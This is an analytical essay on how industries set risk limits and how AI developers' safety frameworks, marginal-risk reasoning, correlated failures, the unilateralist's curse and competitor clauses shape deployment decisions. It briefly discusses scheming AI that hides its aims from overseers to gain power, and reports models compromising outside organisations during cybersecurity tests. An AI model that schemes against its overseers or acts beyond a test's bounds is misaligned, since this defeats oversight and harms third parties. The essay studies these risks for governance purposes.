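# Risk thresholds for a single AI developer when competitors may build anyway

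## How industries set one risk limit for every operator

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Nuclear, aviation and workplace-safety regulators have set such thresholds for decades and apply them to every company they regulate. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly choose their own limits, and each knows that holding back a system may not stop a competitor from releasing a comparable one. People who work on AI safety disagree about what such a limit achieves and whether it should change when competitors change theirs. The older industries are a useful starting point because their regulators have largely removed the problem of competitors going ahead anyway, by holding them all to the same limit.

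A usable threshold has a harm, an exposure and a probability. Write H for the harm (the death of someone living near a plant, say), E for the exposure (a year of operation, an hour of flight) and p for the limit. The activity may go ahead only if

P(H during E) ≤ p.

A risk limit means very little unless it states the period of exposure. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year adds up to about 1 in 200 over fifty years, while the same risk per day adds up to about 1 in 28 over one year.

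### Limits from three regulators

Britain's best-known limits appear in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the document widely. HSE sorts risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society", is unacceptable. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator may carry on if it keeps the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

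HSE adds a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political judgment about the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the installations, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

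The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its limits to the risks people already live with. Before 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a light-water reactor, so regulators relied on conservative assumptions and layers of protection without quantifying the risk they accepted. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident prompted the agency's advisers to ask for quantitative goals, and the Commission adopted them in 1986. For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses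 the two goals as 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 per plant-year (5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶).

Calculating deaths among a plant's neighbours is laborious, so the NRC's staff usually work with the frequencies of two earlier events instead. The guideline for damage to the reactor core is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the guideline for a large release of radioactive material before the neighbours have evacuated is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The staff took the second figure from existing risk studies, and it is roughly the frequency at which a plant would still meet the goal for prompt deaths.

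In aviation, the limit applies to each way an aircraft's systems can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. US regulations require every such condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Less severe failures get looser limits, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. The regulations also require that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and the FAA generally regards a purely numerical analysis as too uncertain to prove that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable.

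Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit for each failure condition by dividing up a limit on all system failures together. The individual limits protect passengers only because the total was set first. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, with aircraft systems responsible for about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour from all system failures. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allotted each one a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

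### Why an operator cannot point to a worse rival

Regulators use these numbers as guidance rather than as automatic cutoffs. HSE calls its limits guidelines and concedes that they "rarely bite", because most industries are far safer than the limits require. The death rate in British construction in 1999/2000, for example, was 1 in 21,438, about one-twentieth of the limit for workers. The Commission decided in 1990 that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and NRC staff use the safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. The FAA's figure is also guidance, and a design that meets it has supplied some, but not necessarily all, of the evidence the agency wants.

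A company that breaks the rules behind these numbers can lose its legal permission to operate, although no official closes a plant by comparing its risk estimate with a single figure. A manufacturer that cannot satisfy the FAA on catastrophic failures does not get a type certificate, the approval an airplane design needs before it can enter service. NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* explains that reactor operators must stay within safe operating limits as part of their licence. The Commission can suspend or revoke the licence of an operator that does not. HSE's inspectors can order dangerous work to stop.

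These rules apply to every operator within an industry, but they differ between industries. The British nuclear document from which HSE took its individual limits, available from ONR (the Office for Nuclear Regulation), cautions against applying precisely the same limits to other hazards. Within one industry, however, an operator cannot excuse its own risk by pointing to a competitor's poor record. Part of the reason is moral. A more dangerous chemical works in the next county does not make a family living beside this one any safer, and HSE traces its upper limits to the premise that all individuals have "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection".

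A licensed industry can hold every operator to one risk limit partly because its regulator can stop any operator that exceeds it. If an airline argued that it should be free to fly a substandard aircraft because its passengers would otherwise book with an even more dangerous carrier, the aviation authority would ground both. The airline's argument could work only if nobody could stop the other carrier, and a licensed industry should have no such operators. Smugglers and unlicensed operators do exist, but regulators do not base the standard on them.

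Voluntary restraint does not change the regulatory limit. Around 1990, the US utility industry and the manufacturer General Electric adopted a core-damage target for new reactors of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guideline. The NRC welcomed the target but declined to make it a requirement. Companies do influence rules while regulators are drafting them. The NRC took public comment on Part 53, its new licensing framework for reactors, and changed a proposal on health objectives before issuing the final version, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The final rule gives applicants some choice in how they demonstrate safety. But for many of the events a design must withstand, they have to use risk metrics "acceptable to the NRC", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for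 New Reactors* (2026).

### GAMAB, a relative standard under a regulator's control

A risk limit can be set by comparison with an existing system rather than as an absolute number. French railways have long used a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". Under this principle, a new metro, tramway or rail system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

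"Globally" allows trade-offs between hazards. For example, an existing line might cause two deaths a decade from driver error and one from accidents at the doors. A driverless replacement that removed the driver errors but doubled the door accidents would pass, because the expected total would fall from three deaths to two.

Under GAMAB, a new system is compared with one already in approved service that has a known safety record, and the operator must persuade the authorities that the two are comparable before the new one can carry passengers. A newly approved system can later become the reference for the next one, so the standard tends to hold or rise over time. This is stricter than letting each operator be no worse than everybody else, which is close to what some AI developers ask for. If operators could choose the most dangerous system anyone was running as their reference, approved or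 not, each more dangerous entrant could lower the standard.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

AI developers face no licensing authority of this kind. Instead, they publish safety frameworks, rules that state which model capabilities require which safeguards, such as filters against misuse, security against theft of the model, and monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had published one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each member's framework covers at least two of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems acting autonomously against human intentions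 or rapidly improving themselves.

A framework centres on the capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. A developer starts from a route to disaster, such as a small group using a model to make a biological weapon, and works out which abilities the model would need. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example. The developer then tests its models for those abilities. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

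A capability threshold thus stands in for a risk threshold, much as core damage stands in for deaths near a reactor. The NRC's staff, however, could use risk studies of actual plants to relate core damage to deaths. AI developers cannot yet relate capabilities to harm with any confidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes their risk estimates as more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and says the numbers that exist often come from expert consultation instead of historical data. A model that crosses a capability threshold may have made some harm possible, but the developer cannot tell from the threshold how probable that harm is. The wording of the final decision reflects this. In the versions that the Forum surveyed, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and neither phrase specifies a probability.

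The developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Even where laws on frontier AI require a published framework, they largely leave its limits to the company. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices at AI developers often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. In the standard process, an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable and later compares its findings with that criterion. A company that decides only when a finished model is ready for release has much more reason to find the risk acceptable. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer weaken its safeguards if a rival's comparable model has weaker ones.

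### AI risk estimates beside the industrial limits

Researchers' published probabilities for AI disasters are far higher than any of the figures above. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a scheming AI, given goal-directed systems capable enough to scheme. A scheming AI hides its aims from its overseers and behaves well in training in order to gain power later. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

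| Source | Harm | Exposure | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | One year | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit |
| HSE | Accident killing 50 or more | One year, one site | 1 in 5,000 | Upper limit |
| NRC | Prompt death of a person near a reactor | One plant-year | 1 in 2 million | Safety goal |
| FAA | One catastrophic failure condition | One flight hour | About 1 in 1 billion | Guidance for a binding rule |
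| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None stated | 1 in 20 | Median judgement |
| Carlsmith | A scheming AI emerges from training | None stated | About 1 in 4 | One author's judgement |

These AI estimates and the industry limits are in different units. Carlsmith's figure can't be converted to a risk of death, because a scheming AI might still fail to harm anyone, but the survey answer can be converted roughly. If the 5% is spread evenly over a century, the yearly probability is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 1 in 2,000. If the outcome were the death of everyone, that would also be each person's yearly risk of dying from it. This is five times HSE's limit for the public and about a thousand times the NRC's goal for prompt deaths. If the 5% is spread over twenty years instead, the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 390.

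That arithmetic deserves only modest weight. The survey figure is a judgement about something that has never happened, it includes outcomes in which people survive without control of their future, and it predates the current generation of models. It also covers AI from every developer together, whereas a reactor licence concerns one plant. HSE cautions that its limit for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations. Still, if the median researcher's estimate is five times too high, the risk exactly equals HSE's limit for the public. The estimate would have to be about a thousand times too high for the risk to meet the NRC's goal. Given the field's own estimates and the present evidence, a regulator like HSE or the NRC seems unlikely to let the activity proceed.

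No regulator holds all AI developers to a common risk limit, so each developer decides for itself. Every reactor operator that exceeds its limits has to stop, but an AI developer that judges its next system too dangerous can stop only itself. If it does, a rival may release a similar system with weaker safeguards, and the people the limit was meant to protect may be no safer. If it goes ahead for that reason, it abandons its limit in the very situation the limit was written for. This leaves open whether a single developer's threshold should cap the risk from its own system or how much its decision changes the risk everyone faces.

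## One developer's risk, the risk it adds and the total from all

Suppose an AI developer promises to accept no more than a 7% risk of catastrophe over the next ten years. A nuclear regulator would consider that far too high, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The promise specifies a harm, an exposure and a probability, but it is still ambiguous because it could apply to any of three quantities.

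The developer's own risk is the probability that its system causes a catastrophe. Total risk is the probability that any developer's system causes one. Added risk is how much higher total risk is if this developer deploys than if it holds back and its rivals respond as they would. A reactor licence deals with something close to own risk. The public has most reason to care about total risk. A developer that defends a release by saying rivals would release something similar anyway is talking about added risk.

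Let p be each developer's own risk and N the number of developers. Suppose also that their systems fail independently, so that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The world avoids a catastrophe only if all N systems stay safe, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N. Therefore

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

To find one developer's added risk, suppose that the others deploy regardless. Its decision then matters only if its own system fails and every other system stays safe. If some other system fails too, the catastrophe happens with or without it. So

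added risk = p(1 − p)^(N−1).

When developers' own risks differ, the risk that one developer adds is its own risk multiplied by each rival's chance of staying safe. This formula leaves out race effects, which are the changes in rivals' speed and care that a developer causes by taking part. These effects could make the true added risk higher or lower.

### Five developers at 10%

If five developers each have an own risk of 10%, the total risk is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Each developer adds 0.1 × 0.9^4, or about 6.6 percentage points, to that total. If the 7% limit applies to own risk, none of the five may deploy. If it applies to added risk, all five may, and the public faces a 41% chance of catastrophe even though every developer has kept its promise. If it applies to total risk and the five share it equally, each must reduce its own risk to about 1.4%. Aviation regulators arrived at their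 one-in-a-billion limit by dividing a limit on total risk in this way.

The five added risks sum to about 33 points, eight short of the total. The missing eight points come from cases in which two or more systems fail. No developer's added risk includes these cases, because each developer can truthfully claim that the catastrophe would have happened without it. Who is responsible in these cases is a hard moral question.

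Even the 6.6 points depend on what each developer expects the others to do. If nobody else deployed, a single developer would add the full 10 points and break a 7% cap. It would add 9 points if one rival had already deployed, 8.1 if two had and 7.3 if three had. The figure falls below the cap, to 6.6, only when all four rivals have deployed. A 7% cap on added risk therefore allows all five developers to deploy if each expects the others to, but allows none to if each expects the others to wait, even though the systems are equally dangerous in both cases.

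The risk a developer adds falls as its rivals become more reckless, even if its own system is no safer. Suppose the other four developers each have an own risk of 50%. The chance that all four stay safe is 0.5^4, about 6%, so the developer at 10% now adds only 0.6 points to a total of about 94%. A cap of one point on added risk would limit this developer to an own risk of about 1.5% if its four rivals were each at 10%, but would allow 16% if they were each at 50%. If they were each at 70%, the chance of all four staying safe would be below 1%, and the cap would permit a system that was certain to cause a catastrophe.

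Assuming the rivals carry on, the 0.6 figure correctly measures how much the developer's restraint would protect the public, but it is useless for judging how safe the developer's own system is, because most of it depends on other companies' systems.

A developer's own risk and the risk it adds are almost equal when risks are small. If five developers each have a 0.1% risk of their own, the total is 0.499%, and each adds 0.0996 percentage points. At one in a billion, the aviation figure, the difference is negligible. The distinction matters in AI because researchers' estimates of the risk are much higher.

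People dispute how much smaller one developer's added risk is than the total. The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *marginal risk is bs* that there are three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's contribution should be only three to ten times lower than the total. He thinks dividing a probability of human extinction by ten is unlikely to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. A reader replied with a hypothetical case in which the ratio is far larger. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone. The first such system built decides the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds under three percentage points, about one-thirtieth of the total.

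Krueger accepted that his ratio works better for small risks. But the reader's example hardly helps the third developer, which would be joining a project with an 86% chance of killing everyone. It would add little risk only because the chance of survival is already so low.

### What the risk is compared with

Added risk is one kind of marginal risk, which is the difference in risk from a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines an AI developer might choose, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think it is sensible to measure marginal risk in general, partly because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate absolute risk well.

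The risk a developer adds depends on the baseline. One of the five developers above adds 10 percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI, but only 6.6 compared with a world in which the other four have deployed. If its new model replaces an equally dangerous previous one, it adds no risk compared with keeping the old model.

A limit on marginal risk needs to specify its baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A developer can't apply this rule without knowing what the rise is measured from. Yet *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which reviewed developers' published policies, found them inconsistent about whether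 to compare against a world before modern AI or against the most dangerous models already available.

For some dangers, a baseline without AI is easy to describe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical rates of, for example, a kind of cyberattack, and estimates each step of the attack first for criminals without language models and then for criminals with them. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable baseline, as the paper notes. Without the AI there is nothing to lose control of, so the AI adds all of the risk.

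If the baseline consists of models already on the market, it rises with every release. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, twenty releases that all comply can raise the risk to 6.7 times its starting level (1.1^20). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. Krueger adds that a developer can always reduce the risk each step adds by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies that each add one point of risk a month together add ten. Ziosi and colleagues list tracking the risk that builds up across the whole industry as an unsolved problem.

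### When every system has the same flaw

Everything so far has assumed that the systems fail independently. Suppose instead that all five developers use a training method with a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, makes every system fail. Each developer's own risk is still 10%. Total risk is also 10%, because either all the systems fail or none does. Each developer's added risk is zero, because if the flaw exists, the other four would cause the catastrophe anyway.

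Real systems probably lie in between. If the shared flaw has a 5% probability and each system otherwise has a separate 5.3% chance of failing, each developer's own risk is still 10%. Total risk is then about 27.5%, and each developer adds 4 percentage points.

| Five developers, one of them considered | Its own risk | Its added risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, all at 10% | 10% | 6.6 points | 41% |
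| Independent failures, the other four at 50% | 10% | 0.6 points | 94% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw | 10% | 4.0 points | 27.5% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 10% | 0 | 10% |

In the last row, even the strictest cap on added risk lets all five developers deploy, because the risk stays at 10% if only one of them stops. If all five stopped, it would fall to zero. A cap on a developer's own risk gives the same result in every row.

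These formulas treat a catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't, which suits human extinction because it can happen only once. Many other harms accumulate. If five systems each have a 10% chance of causing a separate disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.5, whether the systems fail independently or because of a shared flaw. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, there is a 10% chance of five disasters at once. Each developer still adds 0.1 to the expected number, whatever its rivals do. The argument that "it would have happened anyway" is much weaker for these harms, because each disaster has different victims.

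### Which AI failures are likely to be shared

Developers' systems are most likely to fail together where they depend on the same thing, such as the basic technology. Krueger points out that developers build AI in similar ways, so if the uncertainty is about whether the technology is safe at all, five deployments are more like one coin toss than five. Joe Carlsmith's 25% estimate for a scheming AI partly reflected this kind of uncertainty, since it concerned ordinary training methods rather than any one company's use of them.

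Williams and colleagues take a different view of loss of control. They write that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of it, two such models could double the probability, and that several escaped systems might make one another more dangerous. Both views can be right, because a figure such as 1% can express two kinds of uncertainty. If it means there is a 1% chance that the method developers share is fatally unsound, a second model adds little risk. If it means the method is known to cause a disaster in about one of every hundred deployments, a second model nearly doubles the risk. Developers rarely explain which they mean, and the risk probably includes some of each.

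There is decent evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes, at least on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% on a leaderboard of 71 models, where random picking would give 33%, and 42% on another of 349 models, where random picking would give 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for shared developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

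The formula for independent events can be far off, as a simulation by Kim and colleagues shows. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75^20) if the rankings had been independent.

These results give a reason to doubt that a second company's model is an independent check on the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Developers who test one AI system with another could miss the same danger for the same reason. However, wrong answers about exam questions and CVs are very different from catastrophic failures, and neither work measured whether models from different companies become dangerous in the same circumstances.

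Suppliers are another shared cause. In the summer of 2026, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests by the same contractor, Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers blamed a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If each company had run its own tests with an independent 1% chance of such a mistake, the chance of all three making it would have been one in a million, but because they shared a contractor, one mistake was enough to affect all three.

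Misuse risks from different models can share a cause, because the same person could misuse any of them. A terrorist who can get help with a biological weapon from one unguarded model may gain little from a second. According to Williams and colleagues, the second model would add nothing only if the attacker knew about the first, could easily switch to it, and got no extra help from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, an attacker might know about only the more famous model.

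Some failures should be closer to independent across developers. Stealing one company's model doesn't give the thief another's, and an engineer who disables a monitor at one company doesn't affect monitors elsewhere. Harm from accidents involving ordinary users, such as dangerous medical advice, also tends to grow with the number of people exposed, so a second careless developer adds to the harm even if both systems have the same fault.

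For the most extreme dangers, nobody has measured how far developers' failures would be shared. To cap its added risk, a developer still has to estimate this, along with its rivals' risks, which it knows even less well than its own.

### The unilateralist's curse

The examples so far treat each developer's own risk as a known number. In reality, each developer decides using an estimate, and estimates contain errors. When any developer can deploy without the others' consent, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the world faces the danger.

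Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, changing the climate for all of them.

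Suppose eight developers could each release a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. This is the same formula as for total risk, but p is now the chance of a mistaken judgement.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the result from a model in which each agent estimates an initiative's true value, V*, with a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, so the initiative is harmful. A single agent would mistakenly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as the number of agents grows.

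The bias arises entirely because one decision to act outweighs any number of decisions to refrain. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. As a group grows, its highest estimate gets further from the truth, even though averaging all the estimates tends to cancel out their errors.

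The same thing happens in reverse when any one agent can block an initiative. The agent with the most pessimistic estimate then decides whether it goes ahead, as with a treaty that takes effect only if all its signatories ratify it.

### Three proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This helps when their disagreement comes from having seen different evidence. Bostrom and colleagues admit that sharing may be slow or costly, that the information may be dangerous to spread, and that well-informed people often still disagree.

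Agents who can't communicate can adjust their own standards instead. An agent who could act alone should ask how good the initiative is likely to be if everyone else has judged it harmful, since that is the only case in which its decision matters. A careful bidder at an auction does something similar when she asks what the item is probably worth if her bid turns out to be the highest, and bids less as a result. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for initiatives whose values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, when the errors in agents' estimates have the same standard deviation. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, about 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do such calculations in practice.

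The remaining remedy is for each agent to keep their own opinion but let the group decide whether to act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because the outcome would depend on one person's judgement rather than on the most optimistic judgement in the group. More plausibly, agents could defer to existing laws, hold a majority vote, or follow the result they would expect from one. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

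If the eight developers make independent errors 5% of the time, voting reduces the probability of approving the dangerous system from 34%, when each decides alone, to about 1 in 65,000, because at least five would have to make the same mistake. This advantage depends heavily on independence. If all eight rely on the same flawed test, they will all be wrong together 5% of the time, and voting won't help.

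It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act would leave out anyone who judged the project harmful and so never developed the ability. In AI, this would exclude scientists and companies that avoided frontier models because they thought them too dangerous. It would also exclude the public, which bears most of the risk.

### Objections to the curse

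An obvious objection is that people acting alone have done a great deal of good. Bostrom et al. raise it with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may once have been so strong that a bias towards acting alone was useful.

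Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, finds this inadequate. He argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of improving anything still hold people back, so a general principle of deference would slow progress generally. In his view, anyone who wants to stop a project should show what specific harm it would do. He makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but thinks that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals who act alone are a minor factor.

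Hornbein is persuasive about ordinary innovation, where a bad idea usually hurts few people and others can drop it, but less so about AI catastrophes. A developer may be the only party able to judge a new system before release, and a mistake would also hurt everyone who advised against it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. For instance, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will follow and somebody will catch the danger. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three. In these cases, there may be no later stage at which anyone could correct a mistake.

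Another objection, from a reader of *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, is that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good, so its prediction that people will act too often may not hold for those with other motives. AI developers do have other motives, but these mostly favour release, since a company earns nothing from a system it withholds. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of wrongly approving the dangerous system from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the eight released it would rise from 34% to 57%.

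Shared errors are a more serious problem for the 34% figure. If all eight developers made exactly the same errors, the probability that at least one releases the system would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. The evidence that models make similar errors suggests the true figure is between 5% and 34%, assuming each developer is wrong 5% of the time.

### When others hold back and when others have deployed

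The unilateralist's curse implies that a developer should demand more evidence of safety when its rivals have held back. Suppose half of all systems at some level of ability are dangerous, and a developer's tests clear 5% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. If its own system passes, the chance that it is dangerous is about 5%. If the developer learns that a rival ran equally good, independent tests on a comparable system and held back because the system failed, the chance rises to 35%. With two such rivals, it is 83%. The developer would learn much less from a rival that held back for lack of money or that had used the same tests.

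Competitor clauses give the opposite advice, since they let a developer relax once a rival has deployed with weaker safeguards. A rival's restraint is evidence about whether the system is dangerous, but these clauses depend on the idea that the developer now adds little risk, whether or not the system is safe.

A rival's release can also be evidence of safety. If the rival ran equally good, independent tests and would have stopped if its system had failed, its decision to deploy lowers the chance of danger in the example from 5% to about 0.3%. But a competitor clause applies to a rival with weaker safeguards, quite possibly one that would have deployed regardless of its test results. The developer learns nothing about safety from that kind of rival's release, so the chance stays at 5%.

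In Bostrom and colleagues' main model, it matters only whether at least one agent acts, so they don't say what the others should do afterwards. For example, once one country has cooled the planet, the others have nothing left to decide. AI deployments are different if each system can cause a catastrophe separately. Suppose one of the eight developers wrongly releases a system whose own risk is 10%, and the other seven have correctly judged their systems to be just as dangerous. If the seven stay out, total risk is 10%. If they all deploy because a rival has, they are following the worst judgement among the eight, and total risk rises to 57% if the failures are independent. It would stay at 10% only if all the risk came from a flaw the systems share.

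## Company rules that let safeguards fall to a competitor's level

In the last example, seven developers correctly judged their systems too dangerous, then released them because an eighth had released its own. Several AI companies have competitor clauses in their safety frameworks that would let them do a limited version of this.

The reasoning behind these clauses comes from a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics feared that such models would help people make biological weapons or run scams. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Withholding a model protects nobody if the model only repeats instructions that are easy to find online.

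Developers have since applied the same reasoning to their own safeguards, and some compare a new model with a competitor's latest release instead of with a search engine. That comparison is much less stable, because the danger from a search engine changes little from year to year, while every release by one AI company can change how much risk another is willing to accept.

### How the baseline decides the result

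Suppose a developer tests whether its new model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task, and 32% of the novices who use it succeed. The novices' success rate is 30% with a competitor's current model and 25% with the developer's previous model, and it would have been 10% with only the tools of 2021. Trained virologists succeed 60% of the time.

If the developer must add safeguards whenever a model raises the success rate by at least five percentage points, the new model triggers the rule when compared with the 2021 baseline (22 points) or the previous model (7 points), but not when compared with the competitor's model (2 points). It also would not trigger a rule that applied only once novices reached the level of trained virologists.

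Developers use several of these baselines, sometimes within one framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Anthropic's 2026 policy still refers to the best models of 2023 in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

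A developer can define a capability threshold by reference to a fixed date and still use another baseline to decide how strong the safeguards must be once a model crosses it. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic compared capabilities with those of a fixed year but reserved the right to compare safeguards with those of their current rivals.

### The competitor clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI counted at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. They reprinted the passages, which come from the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

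OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no clause allowing it to reduce safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI added one in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

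OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision the next day.

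Another passage in the same framework lets rivals' models influence more routine decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other things, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group reviews which outside models have crossed the same threshold and the evidence about their safeguards. The passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this comparison affected the decision.

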